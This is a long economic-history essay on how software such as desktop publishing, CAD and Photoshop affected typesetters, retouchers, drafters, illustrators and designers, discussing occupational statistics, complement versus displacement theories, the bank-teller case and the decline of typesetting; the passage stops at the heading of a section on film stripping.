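# Which creative occupations survived earlier software automation and which vanished

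## The trades that software changed, and how their jobs are counted

Between about 1970 and 2010, software took over much of the work of four skilled trades. Typesetters, or compositors, turned manuscripts into type and assembled it into pages. Photo retouchers corrected photographs by hand. Drafters drew the detailed plans that builders and manufacturers worked from, and illustrators made pictures to order for books, magazines and advertisements. Some of these trades almost disappeared and others shrank, while graphic design, which used much of the same software, grew. Economists have offered more than one explanation for the difference. The question matters again because generative AI can now produce text, images and page layouts on request.

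Most of the evidence is American because US agencies defined and counted occupations throughout the period. Using it requires some knowledge of how the trades divided work before computers, and some caution with the counts.

### One advertisement and one building, about 1980

The U.S. Department of Labor's *Dictionary of Occupational Titles* (1991) catalogues official job definitions. Many entries name the worker who hands over a piece of work and the worker who receives it next. Officials last revised the entries for these trades between 1977 and 1989, while the old division of labour still existed.

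A full-page colour advertisement for a wristwatch might have shown a photograph of the watch in front of a painted scene, with a headline and a paragraph of copy. An art director met the client, discussed the budget and approach, and worked out the basic idea. A graphic designer then set the size and position of each element, chose the type, and drew a sample layout for the art director to approve. In the U.S. Department of Labor definition, the designer also wrote notes for the workers who would assemble the final page.

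The illustrator studied the layout and painted the scene from models, sketches, memory or imagination, showing it at several stages and making changes. The photograph went to a retoucher. In the U.S. Department of Labor's definition, an airbrush artist cut a masking template with shears, laid it over the print and sprayed on paint to block out a distracting background or build up a missing part. Portrait retouchers pencilled over wrinkles and stray hairs on the negative itself.

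Meanwhile, a production manager sent the text out for typesetting, with instructions on the style and size of type. The official definition of a compositor, which dates from 1977, still describes a worker who picks metal letters from a case and spaces them out line by line. By then, many shops had switched to photocomposition. In that process, according to the careers publisher Vault, an operator at a keyboard produced a punched or magnetic tape, which drove a machine that projected images of letters onto a light-sensitive surface. The type came back to the studio as a strip of photographic paper.

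The paste-up artist assembled the page from the designer's layout. They ruled position marks on a board, trimmed the type and artwork with a knife, and stuck them down with rubber cement or wax. They put items in a different colour on a transparent overlay, and wrote instructions for the printer's camera operator and film stripper on a sheet of tracing paper taped across the top.

At the printer's, a camera or scanner operator turned all this into film, with a separate sheet for each ink. A dot etcher corrected the colour by using chemicals or photographic masks to change the size of the tiny dots that make up a printed picture. The film stripper then taped the pieces of film in position on a layout sheet, cut windows for the pictures, aligned the colours, and passed the assembled sheet to a platemaker. Scanners later allowed one operator to do the work of both the dot etcher and the stripper,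 according to the careers article *Lithographic Worker*. All the work between the finished design and the printing plate is called prepress. If a client changed one word at the film stage, half of these people could have to redo their work.

The U.S. Department of Labor rated each occupation by the time a typical worker needed to learn it. Compositors, dot etchers and the more skilled film strippers were rated at more than four years and up to ten, while graphic designers and illustrators were rated at more than two years and up to four. Training time is only a rough measure of difficulty, since joint committees of unions and employers often set apprenticeship terms, and a long apprenticeship can protect a trade as well as teach it. Still, these ratings are evidence against the idea that software simply eliminated the jobs that were quick to learn.

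Fewer people worked on a building drawing. The architect consulted the client, planned the layout and made sketches. The U.S. Department of Labor defined the drafter's job as turning those sketches into detailed scale drawings. The drafter worked at a drawing board with a T-square and protractor, calculating dimensions and angles and working out how each part related to the whole structure. The drafter also revised the drawings when the architect changed the design. In large offices, senior drafters drew the main plans, junior drafters drew details, and tracers copied corrected sheets for the blueprinter.

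These occupations overlapped. Under the official definitions, an architect also "prepares scale drawings", a graphic designer "may" paste up a layout, and a paste-up artist "may" operate a phototypesetter. Most people who did one stage of the work knew roughly how to do the next, but they paid somebody else to do it because it was slow, or because the equipment was expensive and took practice.

### The software

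- 1960s: computer typesetting. National Academies Press' *Computerized Publishing* put the number of computers in use or on order in the world's printing trade at about 200, three years after a failed first attempt at a newspaper. By April 1967 the field was large enough for Stevens and Little (1967), in *Automatic Typographic-Quality Typesetting Techniques*, to review it for the US National Bureau of Standards.
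- 1982: AutoCAD, a program for computer-aided design (CAD) that ran on personal computers.
- 1984 and 1985: PostScript, Adobe's language for describing a page to a printer, and then PageMaker, a page-layout program from the company Aldus. Together with Apple's laser printer they made desktop publishing possible.
- 1987: Adobe Illustrator, for drawing with lines and curves.
- 1990: Adobe Photoshop, for editing photographs.

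These are dates of first release, and wide use came later. Some printers still used metal type for very large or ornamental letters in the mid-2000s, according to the careers article *Prepress Worker*.

Architects and photoengraving retouchers had computer tools before AutoCAD and Photoshop. The official definition of an architect mentions computer-assisted design in 1981, a year before AutoCAD. The definition of a photoengraving retoucher, revised in 1986, allows for a "Computer-Assisted Retoucher", four years before Photoshop. But the earlier systems were expensive and mostly belonged to specialists. The programs of the 1980s ran on machines that the specialists' customers could buy. As a result, according to Vault, companies and individuals did their own type composition and design.

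### Tasks, occupations and demand

A task is one activity, such as setting a line of type. An occupation is the set of tasks that an employer hires one kind of worker to do. Software changes individual tasks, but statistical agencies count occupations, and a task can continue after the occupation that specialised in it has disappeared.

Graphic design shows how the mix of tasks in a job can change. O*NET OnLine's *Graphic Designers*, an entry in the online database that replaced the *Dictionary*, lists choosing type, preparing digital files for printing, and assembling final layouts among the core tasks. In 1989, assembling the layout was only something a designer "may" do. The comparison needs some care, because the modern entry repeats the old phrase about marking up and pasting almost word for word, though few designers now paste layouts by hand. But preparing digital files has no counterpart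 in the 1989 definition, which left making film to the printer.

Occupational substitution occurs when workers in one occupation use software to do what another occupation used to do for them. For example, when a designer sets type on a personal computer instead of sending copy to a typesetter, the typesetting still gets done, but the typesetter loses an order.

Software is a substitute for an occupation when its spread lowers demand for that occupation's labour, and a complement when it raises that demand. Both terms refer to the net effect, so a program that speeds up nine tenths of a drafter's tasks can still be a complement if customers respond by ordering enough extra drawings. The same program can also be a complement to one occupation and a substitute for another.

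Demand elasticity is the percentage rise in the quantity customers buy when the price falls by one per cent. If drawings become 10 per cent cheaper and customers order 20 per cent more of them, the elasticity is about 2. If they order 5 per cent more, it is about 0.5. A town needs only so many telephone directories, however little the typesetting costs, but cheaper leaflets may attract customers who never had anything printed before.

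### Four ways of counting workers

Every ten years the Census Bureau asked a large sample of households what work each person did, and sorted the answers into occupational titles. Since 2005 the annual American Community Survey has done this instead. *Trends in Artist Occupations* (Ellis and Beresford, 1994), a study for the National Endowment for the Arts, describes the defects in the census counts. The census recorded only the job at which a person worked the most hours, so an illustrator who spent more time waiting on tables than drawing was counted as a waiter. Some people left answers blank, and clerks made coding errors.

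The titles were also very broad. "Designers" covered nearly 100 detailed occupations, including art directors, graphic designers, floral decorators and window dressers. The category grew by 156 per cent between 1970 and 1990, but the total doesn't show how much of that growth was in graphic design.

A fall in the count can also mislead. The number of college teachers of art, drama and music appeared to drop by half over the same twenty years. But during the 1980s the number of college teachers who gave no subject rose, and Ellis and Beresford thought that some of the missing art teachers were probably among them.

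The Current Population Survey (CPS) is a monthly survey of about 60,000 households. It covers the self-employed and provides figures for every year, so it is the natural source for a year-by-year history. But it samples only about one American worker in two thousand, so an occupation of 20,000 people appears as about ten respondents in a given month. Annual averages are more reliable, but the improvement is limited because interviewers return to the same households several times. A change in a small trade's numbers from one year to the next may be due to chance.

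The employer survey, now called Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics (OEWS), goes to workplaces instead. Employers report how many people they have on the payroll in each occupation and what they pay them, and the sample is large enough to count small trades. But the survey omits the self-employed, which hardly matters for typesetters in a newspaper plant but makes it nearly unusable for counting illustrators. Artists held about 149,000 jobs in 2002, and more than half of artists were self-employed, according to official figures reprinted by Edinformatics. The omission can also distort a trend. If a magazine dismisses its staff retoucher and then hires the same person as a freelancer, the survey total falls by one even though that person is still working as a retoucher.

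The last source is the ten-year projections that the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) publishes with its careers handbook. In the late 1970s the BLS revised them every two years (Bureau of Labor Statistics 1979). Each edition starts from an estimate of current employment, which in modern editions adds self-employed workers from the CPS to payroll jobs from the employer survey. For trades with many freelancers, this estimate is often the best single number available, but it counts jobs, so a person with two jobs is counted twice. The forecast is evidence of what informed people expected, not of what then happened.

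### The break around 2000

A worse problem affects all four sources. The federal government replaced its list of occupations around 2000, so counts from before and after the change are not directly comparable. Statisticians call this a classification break. The CPS switched to the new list in January 2003, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Historical CPS employment for 1983-99* calls the result a "complete break in comparability" at every level of detail.

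They also tried to repair it, using survey records from 2000 to 2002 that were coded under both the old and the new systems. From these records they could see what share of each old category went to each new one. For example, 92 per cent of the old construction industry category stayed in construction, and the rest was spread across other categories. They then applied these shares to the totals for 1983 to 1999.

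The repair is of little use for the trades discussed here because it covers only major occupational groups, with no series for typesetters or retouchers. It also assumes that the 2000 to 2002 shares held in earlier years, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics acknowledges is a weakness. If a trade had already lost most of its members by 2000, the few who remained are a poor guide to how its 1985 workforce would have divided among the new titles.

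The new list merged typesetters, film strippers and platemakers into one category, so the category total doesn't show how many were typesetters. Its current description, O*NET OnLine's *Prepress Technicians and Workers*, covers page formatting, digital and photographic typesetting and platemaking, and includes "Prepress Stripper" and "Plate Maker" among the job titles that workers report. The new list also grouped illustrators with painters and sculptors, in a category that still exists as O*NET OnLine's *Fine Artists, Including Painters, Sculptors, and Illustrators*. Graphic designers and art directors each gained their own title, so the count of designers became more precise while the counts of the older trades became less so.

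The official categories for these workers had been changing for some time before that. The U.S. Department of Labor classed setting type by hand as graphic art work, but put "cold type" composition, which uses no molten metal, in a separate division with word processing. A compositor who switched from hand-setting type to a keyboard could therefore be reclassified from the printing crafts to office work without changing workplaces. Retouching never had a single category. The 1991 catalogue divides it among photograph retouchers, airbrush artists, print spotters, photoengraving retouchers and dot etchers.

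A comparison that spans 2000 is therefore suspect unless somebody has matched the categories by hand. Changes within one classification, before or after the break, are much safer evidence.

### What it means for an occupation to survive

People who disagree about whether a trade survived sometimes mean different things by "survived." One meaning is that the job title still has an official category, as "drafter" does and "paste-up artist" does not. Titles are easy to check, but statisticians decide which ones to list, and they may merge a trade into another category because it has become too small to measure.

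Survival can also refer to the number of jobs, as it usually does in economics. Jobs can be counted in absolute terms or as a share of the labour force. According to Ellis and Beresford's figures, the labour force grew by 55 per cent between 1970 and 1990, so an occupation that kept the same number of workers lost more than a third of its share.

Pay can move separately from both. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Outlook in Printing Occupations* (1953) gives average hourly earnings in printing of $1.86 in March 1950, 30 per cent more than the $1.43 in manufacturing as a whole. A trade can lose a premium like that without losing any jobs.

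Job counts also do not record what happens to the people who leave an occupation. If a thousand typesetters retrain and find work as designers, the number of typesetters falls by a thousand and the number of designers rises by a thousand. The totals change in the same way if those typesetters become unemployed while a thousand design graduates find their first jobs. Only evidence that follows individuals can distinguish the two cases.

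A simple rule based on jobs and titles is enough to compare the four trades. An occupation *vanished* if it lost at least four fifths of its jobs or its separate official title. It *shrank* if it lost between one fifth and four fifths of its jobs, and it *held* if it lost less than one fifth or grew. These thresholds are only a convention, and a trade that lost 79 per cent of its jobs was hardly in better health than one that lost 81. The title test is cruder still, because it makes sense only for trades that had their own line in the employment counts to begin with, as typesetters did. Illustrators did not, so they have to be judged on job numbers alone, which freelance work and broad categories make harder to interpret. The rule also leaves out pay and what happened to individual workers, so an occupation can count as having held even if it became a worse way to earn a living.

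## Two accounts of what software does to an occupation

Researchers who explain why software shrinks some trades and enlarges others tend to focus on either the tasks workers keep or the tasks they lose. In the complement account, which the economists James Bessen and David Autor hold, software usually takes over only part of an occupation's work, so each worker produces more, the product gets cheaper, and customers may buy so much more of it that employers need extra staff. In the replacement account, which draws on other economists and on sociologists of the skilled crafts, an employer who buys a machine to do a craftsman's work needs fewer craftsmen and has less reason to pay well for those who stay.

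Each side accepts that the other's mechanism exists. They disagree about which mechanism usually has the larger effect, and about how much growth in the total number of jobs helps the people who held the old ones.

### Partial automation

Bessen developed desktop publishing software in the 1980s, according to Boston University School of Law's *Automation Doesn’t Mean Automatic Unemployment*, and demand for traditional typesetting then fell while demand for graphic designers rose. Later, as an economist, he asked how often machines eliminate a whole occupation. In *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations*, Bessen (2016) looked for the 271 detailed occupations of the 1950 census in the categories of 2010. Many had disappeared, some because customers no longer wanted their services, as with boarding-house keepers, and others because newer technology had made them obsolete, as with telegraph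 operators. He could attribute only one disappearance, that of the elevator operator, largely to automation.

The check leaves out several kinds of loss. Telegraph operators don't count as lost to automation because people stopped sending telegrams, even though they stopped because of a new technology. Typesetters don't count either, because Bessen treats their tasks as having passed to designers with computers. An occupation could also lose nine tenths of its members and not count, as long as the census still listed it, though it would have vanished under the four-fifths rule. The check does show that machines rarely take over every task in a job, which is enough for Bessen's argument.

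He also revisited a 2013 study in which Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne rated 37 occupations, including accountants, as fully automatable with the technology of the day. Three years later, employers had fully automated none of them. That is a short time for such a test, but the result is consistent with the census check.

Bessen's favourite example of partial automation is weaving. Over the nineteenth century, American inventors eliminated 98 per cent of the labour needed to weave a yard of cotton cloth. They did this one task at a time, for example by speeding up the replacement of empty bobbins and the repair of broken threads. The number of weavers still rose, because people bought so much more cloth once it was cheap. With each yard taking one fiftieth of the old labour, sales had to grow more than fiftyfold for jobs to increase. Some of that growth must have come from a larger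 and richer population, so the case doesn't isolate the effect of price. Weaving jobs increased through the 1920s, then levelled off and declined, as people who already had plenty of cloth responded less to each further price cut.

*Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?* (Autor, 2015) explains why the tasks left after automation may become more valuable. It uses a model by the economist Michael Kremer in which a product is worthless if any one step in making it fails. Kremer named the model after the O-ring whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. In an invented example, a page is usable only if three steps all succeed. If two of the steps each succeed half the time, a worker who raises the success rate of the third from 80 to 90 per cent adds only 2.5 usable pages per hundred. If software makes the other two steps 95 per cent reliable, the same improvement adds 9. An employer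 should then be willing to pay more for a person who is good at the third step.

The argument depends on who does that step. Autor (2014), *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth*, uses the example of a building site. Excavators and cranes do most of the lifting and digging, and they have made a skilled operator's judgement more valuable, but a labourer who can use only a shovel will generally see his wages fall. For skilled workers to gain, Autor adds, demand for the product must also respond, and the remaining tasks must be hard enough to learn that newcomers don't compete the pay gain away. He thought demand for professional work, including design, had more than kept pace with productivity.

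In the same paper, Autor observes that the computers that help professionals also replace many of their assistants. Drafters and paste-up artists were such assistants, so even someone who accepted the complement account should have expected them to lose work.

### The bank teller

Bank tellers became the standard modern example. The number of cash machines in the United States rose from about 100,000 in 1995 to 400,000 in 2010, yet by Autor's figures the number of tellers rose from about 500,000 in 1980 to about 550,000 in 2010. Bessen argues that cash machines made a branch cheaper to run, so banks opened more branches. Between 1988 and 2004, tellers per branch fell by more than a third while the number of urban branches rose by more than 40 per cent. Banks also found that tellers with less cash to count could sell loans and credit cards.

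With two thirds as many tellers per branch and 1.4 times as many branches, the total comes to about 0.93 of what it was, so cheaper branches better explain why teller jobs held up than why their number grew. Deregulation also let banks open branches that the law had forbidden, and some of those would have opened even if cash machines had never existed. Over the full thirty years, tellers fell as a share of all workers. Autor warned readers not to treat the case as typical, but Bessen thought it might be more representative than exceptional.

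Teller employment has since fallen steeply, as successive editions of the official careers handbook show. An edition of *Tellers* from the late 2000s put the number of jobs at 608,000 in 2006 and forecast 689,000 for 2016. The 2012 edition gave 560,000 for 2010. The current entry, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Tellers* (2026), gives 339,200 for 2025, 44 per cent below the 2006 figure, and projects 294,500 for 2035. Most of the fall came after 2010, so an observer that year would have classed tellers as an occupation that had held up.

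The decline began before Bessen published his paper. *Employed full time*, a household survey series in the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED database, shows 332,000 full-time tellers in 2010 and 265,000 in 2013. The number fell to a low of 163,000 in 2023, then rose to 183,000 in 2025.

*Why ATMs didn’t kill bank teller jobs, but the iPhone did* (Oks, 2026) argues that cash machines took over most of the teller's job but left banks with a reason to keep branches, and that mobile banking on smartphones removed that reason. The number of commercial bank branches per person peaked in 2009 and has since fallen by nearly 30 per cent. The Bureau of Labor Statistics also attributes the decline in branches to online banking, though it expects video kiosks and more capable cash machines to reduce the number of tellers in each remaining branch as well.

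Bessen could answer that mobile banking isn't automation in his sense. He puts self-service in a separate category because it moves work to the customer without necessarily reducing it, as when an airport kiosk has travellers do the ticket agent's work. But customers also serve themselves at cash machines, which Bessen counts as automation, and the distinction matters little to tellers. The later figures undermine any forecast based on 1980 to 2010, when banks still opened more branches as branches became cheaper.

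### How much demand has to grow

The complement account rests on a condition that takes a few lines to derive. Suppose new software multiplies each worker's output by a factor A, and competition forces sellers to pass on the whole saving, so that the price falls to 1/A of its old level. Write ε for the elasticity of demand and assume that it stays the same at every price. Customers then buy A^ε times as much as before. Since each worker now produces A times as much, the number of workers needed changes as follows:

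jobs after ÷ jobs before = A^ε ÷ A = A^(ε − 1)

Jobs increase if the elasticity of demand is above 1 and decrease if it is below 1. At exactly 1, sales grow just enough to keep the number of jobs the same.

Whether the occupation shrinks or grows depends on the elasticity, as an invented example shows. A hundred typesetters each need 60 minutes to compose a page, and software cuts the time to 20 minutes, so A is 3 and the price of composition falls by two thirds. With an elasticity of 0.5, customers order 1.73 times as many pages, and the trade needs only 58 typesetters. With an elasticity of 1.5, they order 5.2 times as many pages, and the trade needs 173.

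If designers use the same software to compose 90 per cent of the pages themselves, typesetters keep only a tenth of the 173 jobs, or about 17, even in the favourable case with an elasticity of 1.5. Total hours spent on composition still rise by 73 per cent, but the number of typesetting jobs falls by 83 per cent. Keeping all hundred typesetters at work would require an elasticity of about 3.1.

The favourable result also weakens when the task is a small part of what the customer pays for. The price of a leaflet covers paper, printing and design as well as composition. If composition makes up 10 per cent of that price, cutting its cost by two thirds makes the leaflet less than 7 per cent cheaper. At an elasticity of 1.5, sales rise by only 11 per cent, and the trade needs 37 of its hundred typesetters, hardly more than the 35 it would need at an elasticity of 0.5. Saving all the jobs would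 take an elasticity of about 16. For a small improvement, employment rises only if the elasticity multiplied by the task's share of the price exceeds 1.

That calculation assumes that every leaflet needs a fixed amount of composition. In practice customers may use the saving to ask for more elaborate pages or more rounds of revision, and employers may shift work towards whichever occupation has become cheaper. Bessen includes shifts of this kind in his model through the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how readily employers replace one occupation's services with another's when their relative price changes. Let S be an occupation's share of the wage bill, and suppose that labour is the only cost and price equals cost. If that occupation's productivity rises by 1 per cent, then its own employment changes by about σ − 1 + S(ε − σ) per cent, and employment in each of the other occupations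 changes by about S(ε − σ) per cent. (Bessen's printed equations divide the last term by ε, which alters its size but not its sign.)

The expression for the other occupations applies to a typesetter whose customers have bought computers. When σ is larger than ε, the expression is negative because employers switch to designers faster than the market grows. The typesetter then loses work because designers have become more productive. Bessen treats desktop publishing as an example of this. Designers had been sending layouts out to typesetters, marking up the results and sending them back for correction, and making the changes on their own screens was quicker.

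### Displacement

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo describe production as a range of tasks, some done by people and some by machines. When a machine takes over a task, it replaces the worker rather than making the worker better at it. Acemoglu and Restrepo call the resulting loss of demand for labour the displacement effect. Lower costs may expand output enough to make up for the loss, and new tasks for people may appear, but neither has to happen. On this view, mediocre machines are the most harmful, because a machine that costs almost as much as the worker still replaces the worker but barely lowers the price, which gives customers little reason to buy more.

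In his 2014 paper, Autor accepts that substitution is the first-order effect of cheaper computing. He cites the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that the real cost of a standard set of computations had fallen at least 1.7 trillion-fold since manual calculation, mostly after 1980. Computers took over routine tasks first because programmers could write down the rules.

The demand formula has a weakness that favours the replacement account. If software eliminates 98 per cent of the labour in a task, as in weaving, A is 50, and at an elasticity of 1.5 the number of jobs rises sevenfold. If it eliminates the last 2 per cent too, the number of jobs falls to zero. Bessen makes this difference central to his case, since almost all automation is partial. But the remaining 2 per cent protects an occupation only if its own members keep doing it. Once a task takes about a minute instead of an hour,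 a worker in a neighbouring occupation may as well do it. That worker needs enough skill to operate the software, which can be far less than the old job required.

### The decline of craft

Sociologists reached a similar conclusion by another route. Braverman (1974), in *Labor and Monopoly Capital*, argued that employers divide skilled work by separating planning from execution, which gives them control over workers and lets them pay less for each part. According to *Continuity and Change in Labor Process Analysis*, he believed that twentieth-century work generally tended to degrade workers' skills and reduce their control. Jacobin's *A Half-Century of Harry Braverman’s Labor and Monopoly Capital* (2025) points out that Braverman himself thought it too crude to claim that every job becomes steadily simpler. Readers often reduce his argument to that claim.

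Printing was an obvious place to test the idea because printers had long been the model of the skilled manual worker, with strong unions and considerable control over the shop floor. In *Industrial Transformation and the Decline of Craft*, Wallace and Kalleberg (1982) used annual data on the American printing industry from 1931 to 1978 to relate changes in skill to changes in equipment. Skill levels fell over the period, and the shift to more capital-intensive methods accounted for most of the fall. In their account, profit margins declined after the Second World War, and large printing firms responded by buying more sophisticated equipment, above all computerised typesetting, which turned craft work into routine. *Impact of Technology on Work and Jobs In the Printing Industry* locates this loss of skill in the composing room, where the typesetters worked.

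The dates strengthen the argument because the series stops in 1978, seven years before PageMaker. Typesetting had therefore lost much of its craft content while specialists still did it on specialized machines. A study that counted only jobs could have missed this change.

Wallace and Kalleberg also argued that relations between employers and workers affected which technology the industry adopted. *Accounting for Labor's Share* (Kalleberg, Wallace and Raffalovich, 1984), a study of printing and publishing from 1946 to 1978, found that labour received a larger share of the industry's income when unions were stronger. If part of a printer's wage came from the union's bargaining power, a fall in that wage doesn't by itself show that the skill had become less useful. New equipment that let employers do without union members could also have lowered it.

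The printing result may not extend far to other work. *Deciphering Prometheus* (Spenner 1983) reviewed research on changes in skill. Studies of the whole economy suggested little net change in recent years, while case studies showed skill rising in some industries and falling in others. A researcher who chooses to study a famous craft because it is in trouble will therefore find decline. The separation of planning from execution also fits the later history of design poorly, since a designer with a page-layout program both plans and assembles the page, which different people used to do. Braverman's theory explains what happened to typesetters better than it explains who took over their work.

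### Bessen's regressions

Cases can be chosen to suit either account, so Bessen also looked for a pattern across the whole workforce. He matched 317 occupations across the American censuses of 1980, 1990 and 2000 and the American Community Survey of 2013. He then compared each occupation's growth in hours worked over each period with the share of its workers who used a computer on the job, taken from special supplements to the Current Population Survey. He used computer use as a proxy for automation, reasoning that somebody has to operate the automated system and that the data will record computer use in that person's occupation.

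Bessen found that occupations that used computers more grew faster. His estimates imply that where 42 per cent of workers used computers, the average level, hours grew about 1.7 per cent a year faster than in an occupation with no computers. That figure adjusts for how easily employers could move the work abroad; without the adjustment it is about 1.1 per cent. Both are large compared with the average occupation's growth of 1.2 per cent a year. The link was strongest in the 1980s and was also present among occupations with many routine tasks.

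Those figures leave out how computer use in one occupation affects others in the same industry. Bessen ran a second set of regressions on more than 16,000 combinations of occupation and industry, covering 1980 to 2013 as a single period, and added a measure of computer use across the rest of the industry. An occupation tended to grow more slowly when other workers in its industry used computers more. In a summary for general readers, Bessen described this process as "humans using machines to replace other humans". When this effect was combined with that of an occupation's own computer use, average computer use was associated with growth of 0.45 per cent a year.

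The 0.45 per cent estimate comes from one of three versions of the regression. The other two give 0.11 and 0.13 per cent, neither of which is distinguishable from zero. The estimated harm from other people's computers is also imprecise, and is not significant at the usual 5 per cent level in any of the three versions. The difference between 1.7 and 0.45 does not measure the loss from occupational substitution, because the two figures come from different models. The safest reading is that computers did little to raise or lower the total amount of work.

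Bessen says his analysis isn't strictly causal. He checked whether growth in an occupation led to computer use, and found that computer use in one decade predicted growth in the next, while growth didn't predict later computer use. That makes reverse causation less likely, but it doesn't rule out a third factor. In his data, computers were most common in well-paid occupations and in those that required a degree. If demand for graduates' work was rising for other reasons, part of that rise would appear in his estimates as an effect of computers.

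Two of Bessen's choices about data matter especially for creative trades. He excluded the self-employed, and so missed many illustrators and freelance designers. He also dropped 24 occupations that did not appear in every census he used. They made up less than 3 per cent of the sample, so dropping them can hardly have changed the average, but a study of surviving categories is a poor guide to how often categories disappear. His measure of computer use is also hard to interpret for typesetters. Printing firms had used computers since the 1960s, so a typesetter could be a regular computer user in a trade that was losing its work to other computer users.

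Both sides can cite these results. Supporters of the complement account can point out that computerised occupations grew and that computer use didn't reduce total employment. Supporters of the replacement account can point out that among the lowest-paid quarter of occupations, where only 17 per cent of workers used computers, the net effect was a loss of 0.43 per cent a year, while middle- and high-wage occupations gained. If designers gained roughly what typesetters lost, the average effect would still be close to zero.

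### Where the accounts part

Employment figures for a single trade often fit both accounts. In the invented example, the hundred typesetters fall to 58 if the elasticity is 0.5 and no work moves to other occupations, but also if the elasticity is 1.5 and designers take over two thirds of the pages. The total time people spend on composition falls in the first case and rises a lot in the second. To tell the accounts apart, a researcher has to check whether the old trade's tasks moved into other people's jobs and whether those occupations grew at the right time.

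A count of workers can't show whether demand grew. The best evidence would be the number of pages, drawings or retouched photographs that customers bought, and what they paid. The timing also matters, because the weavers and the bank tellers both had decades of growth before they declined. Demand can also rise for reasons unrelated to software, as it did for bank branches after deregulation, so a trade's job growth may be due to a booming market instead.

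Autor and Braverman describe the effect on skill by looking at different workers. Autor's excavator driver becomes more valuable and Braverman's craftsman less so, though both may work on the same site. Bessen found that pay became more unequal within occupations that used computers heavily. He suggests that the new methods were costly to learn, so abler workers learned them and earned more, while some established workers kept to the old methods for lower pay because they would have lost even more by leaving. The average wage in a trade can hide this split. In a later model by Autor and Neil Thompson, the outcome depends on whether software removes the expert or the inexpert part of a job.

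The accounts differ most over who got the new jobs. Bessen told Boston University School of Law that many typesetters learned computer skills and became desktop publishers. The anthropologist Eve Hochwald studied New York newspapers after computerised typesetting arrived in the mid-1970s. She found that clerical jobs regarded as women's work, along with professional and technical jobs for both sexes, replaced skilled manual jobs that men had traditionally held. This could have happened even if very few printers moved into the new jobs.

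Better records exist for the Netherlands, where Bessen and his colleagues followed about five million workers at nearly 36,500 firms from 2000 to 2016. Workers whose employers invested in automation lost, on average, the equivalent of 11 per cent of a year's pay over the following five years. Unemployment, disability and welfare benefits offset only 13 per cent of that loss.

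## Typesetting: did the work disappear or pass to designers?

Typesetters lost their jobs in two waves, and designers took over the work only in the second. From about 1970, computers let newspapers and printers set the same pages with fewer typesetters. Since 1985, page-layout programs have let designers, editors and office staff set type themselves, and hardly anyone now works as a typesetter.

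### The composing room

On 26 July 1976 managers at the *Miami Herald* unplugged the paper's last Linotype machines and began producing the whole newspaper by computer. The reporter Otis White described the change in a 1984 article for the Alicia Patterson Foundation. Columns of type on glossy paper, produced by a small machine, replaced the metal pages that printers had wheeled about on steel tables. Compositors had served five-year apprenticeships, but an average person could learn the new paste-up work in six months. The paper had employed about 225 printers and now needed about 120.

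In White's account, machines took over the work, and none of it passed to people outside the composing room. Cheaper typesetting presumably gave the *Herald* little reason to print a longer paper, since composition was only one of its costs.

Membership of the International Typographical Union, which represented most unionised printers, followed a similar course. It peaked at 114,266 in 1968, stood at 112,001 in 1970 and fell to 77,148 by 1982. That is a loss of about a third, although the caption to White's membership table gives it as half. Nearly two thirds of the loss after 1970 came between 1972 and 1978, years before PageMaker was released.

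Union membership is an imperfect measure of jobs. The *Herald* had non-union printers, whose departure would not have changed the union's total. Membership could also fall without any loss of jobs if work moved to non-union shops.

According to *As the Ink Fades* (Neuschatz, 2017), the typesetters' union set the standards in typesetting for most of the twentieth century and lost power because it failed to adapt as the work moved from type shops to office desks. It is hard to see what adaptation would have been enough, since the union could bargain with employers who bought new machines but had no leverage over customers who stopped sending copy.

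By 1984 newspapers expected the next step to be pagination, which White described as a system that would let an editor design a whole page on a screen. A manager at the *Herald* thought it would arrive within two to eight years and that the composing room would then need about 35 people.

### Why designers stopped sending type out

In 1980, a designer who sent out copy for typesetting had to decide how the type would look before seeing it. The designer estimated how much room the text would take, specified the type and waited for the typesetter to send back a strip of set text. If a paragraph ran two lines too long, the designer marked up the proof, sent it back, waited for a new strip, checked it for new mistakes and pasted it down. Every change the client made meant repeating these steps.

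Clients often asked for changes late because the first realistic proof they saw, the printer's "blueline", was made from finished film, after most of the expensive work was done. According to CreativePro's *More Print Than Not*, jobs too often took twice as long and cost twice as much as expected.

With a page-layout program, a designer could pick a smaller type size and see the paragraph fit. Choosing the type also set it, so the designer no longer had to send instructions to a typesetter.

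A little algebra shows why this worked even for designers who were bad at typesetting. Suppose a correction takes a typesetter t minutes and takes the designer k times as long. Sending it out also costs h minutes of marking up, delivery, checking and pasting. If everyone's time costs the same, the designer should make the change alone whenever

k × t < t + h, which is the same as h > (k − 1) × t

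In a hypothetical case, a typesetter needs 2 minutes to make a correction and a designer needs 6. Sending the correction out saves time only if the hand-off takes less than 4 minutes, which is barely enough for a messenger to cross the street and back. For a long book with few changes, the typesetter might need 600 minutes and the designer 1,800, so sending it out saves time if the hand-off takes less than 1,200 minutes.

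Better software made the typesetter's position worse. Suppose a new program halves the time both people need for a correction, to 1 minute for the typesetter and 3 minutes for the designer. Sending the job to the typesetter now saves time only if the hand-off takes less than 2 minutes, whereas before the limit was 4. The typesetter could keep getting faster without winning the work back, because the delay came from passing the job back and forth.

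Designers also no longer needed the typesetter's equipment. According to a history of the trade on the printing website WhatTheyThink, the owners of a chain of San Francisco Bay Area copy shops foresaw how desktop publishing would work when they attended its launch in 1985. Designers would make pages on their own computers, check them on a 300-dot-per-inch laser printer, and take a disk to a shop that owned a 1,200-dot machine. These shops, known as service bureaus, soon appeared. They kept the expensive machine in use by running many customers' files, but they didn't need to set the type.

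The results were often worse at first. Designers who had covered typesetters' proofs with corrections "suddenly lowered their standards", according to WhatTheyThink, though programs such as QuarkXPress and Adobe InDesign later restored much of the lost quality automatically. Typesetters who counted on customers to insist on fine spacing had misjudged how much those customers would pay for it. Clients liked desktop mock-ups because they looked finished, and CreativePro describes a typesetter who printed unfinished work on blue paper to remind clients that it wasn't final. CreativePro also reports that some designers used the time they saved to design more alternatives for clients.

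North America had about 4,000 typesetting firms at the peak. Between 1985 and 1995 the number fell to a few, which specialised in proofreading and coding text for electronic use.

Some of the work passed to people other than designers. *Prepress Technicians and Workers*, an entry in a late-2000s edition of the official careers handbook, describes typesetting and layout moving from printing plants to advertising agencies, design firms and large corporations. Companies prepared their own newsletters and reports, and newspaper writers and editors did more of the composition. This spread makes the transfer hard to measure, because an editor who spends an hour a day laying out pages is still counted as an editor.

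### Film stripping

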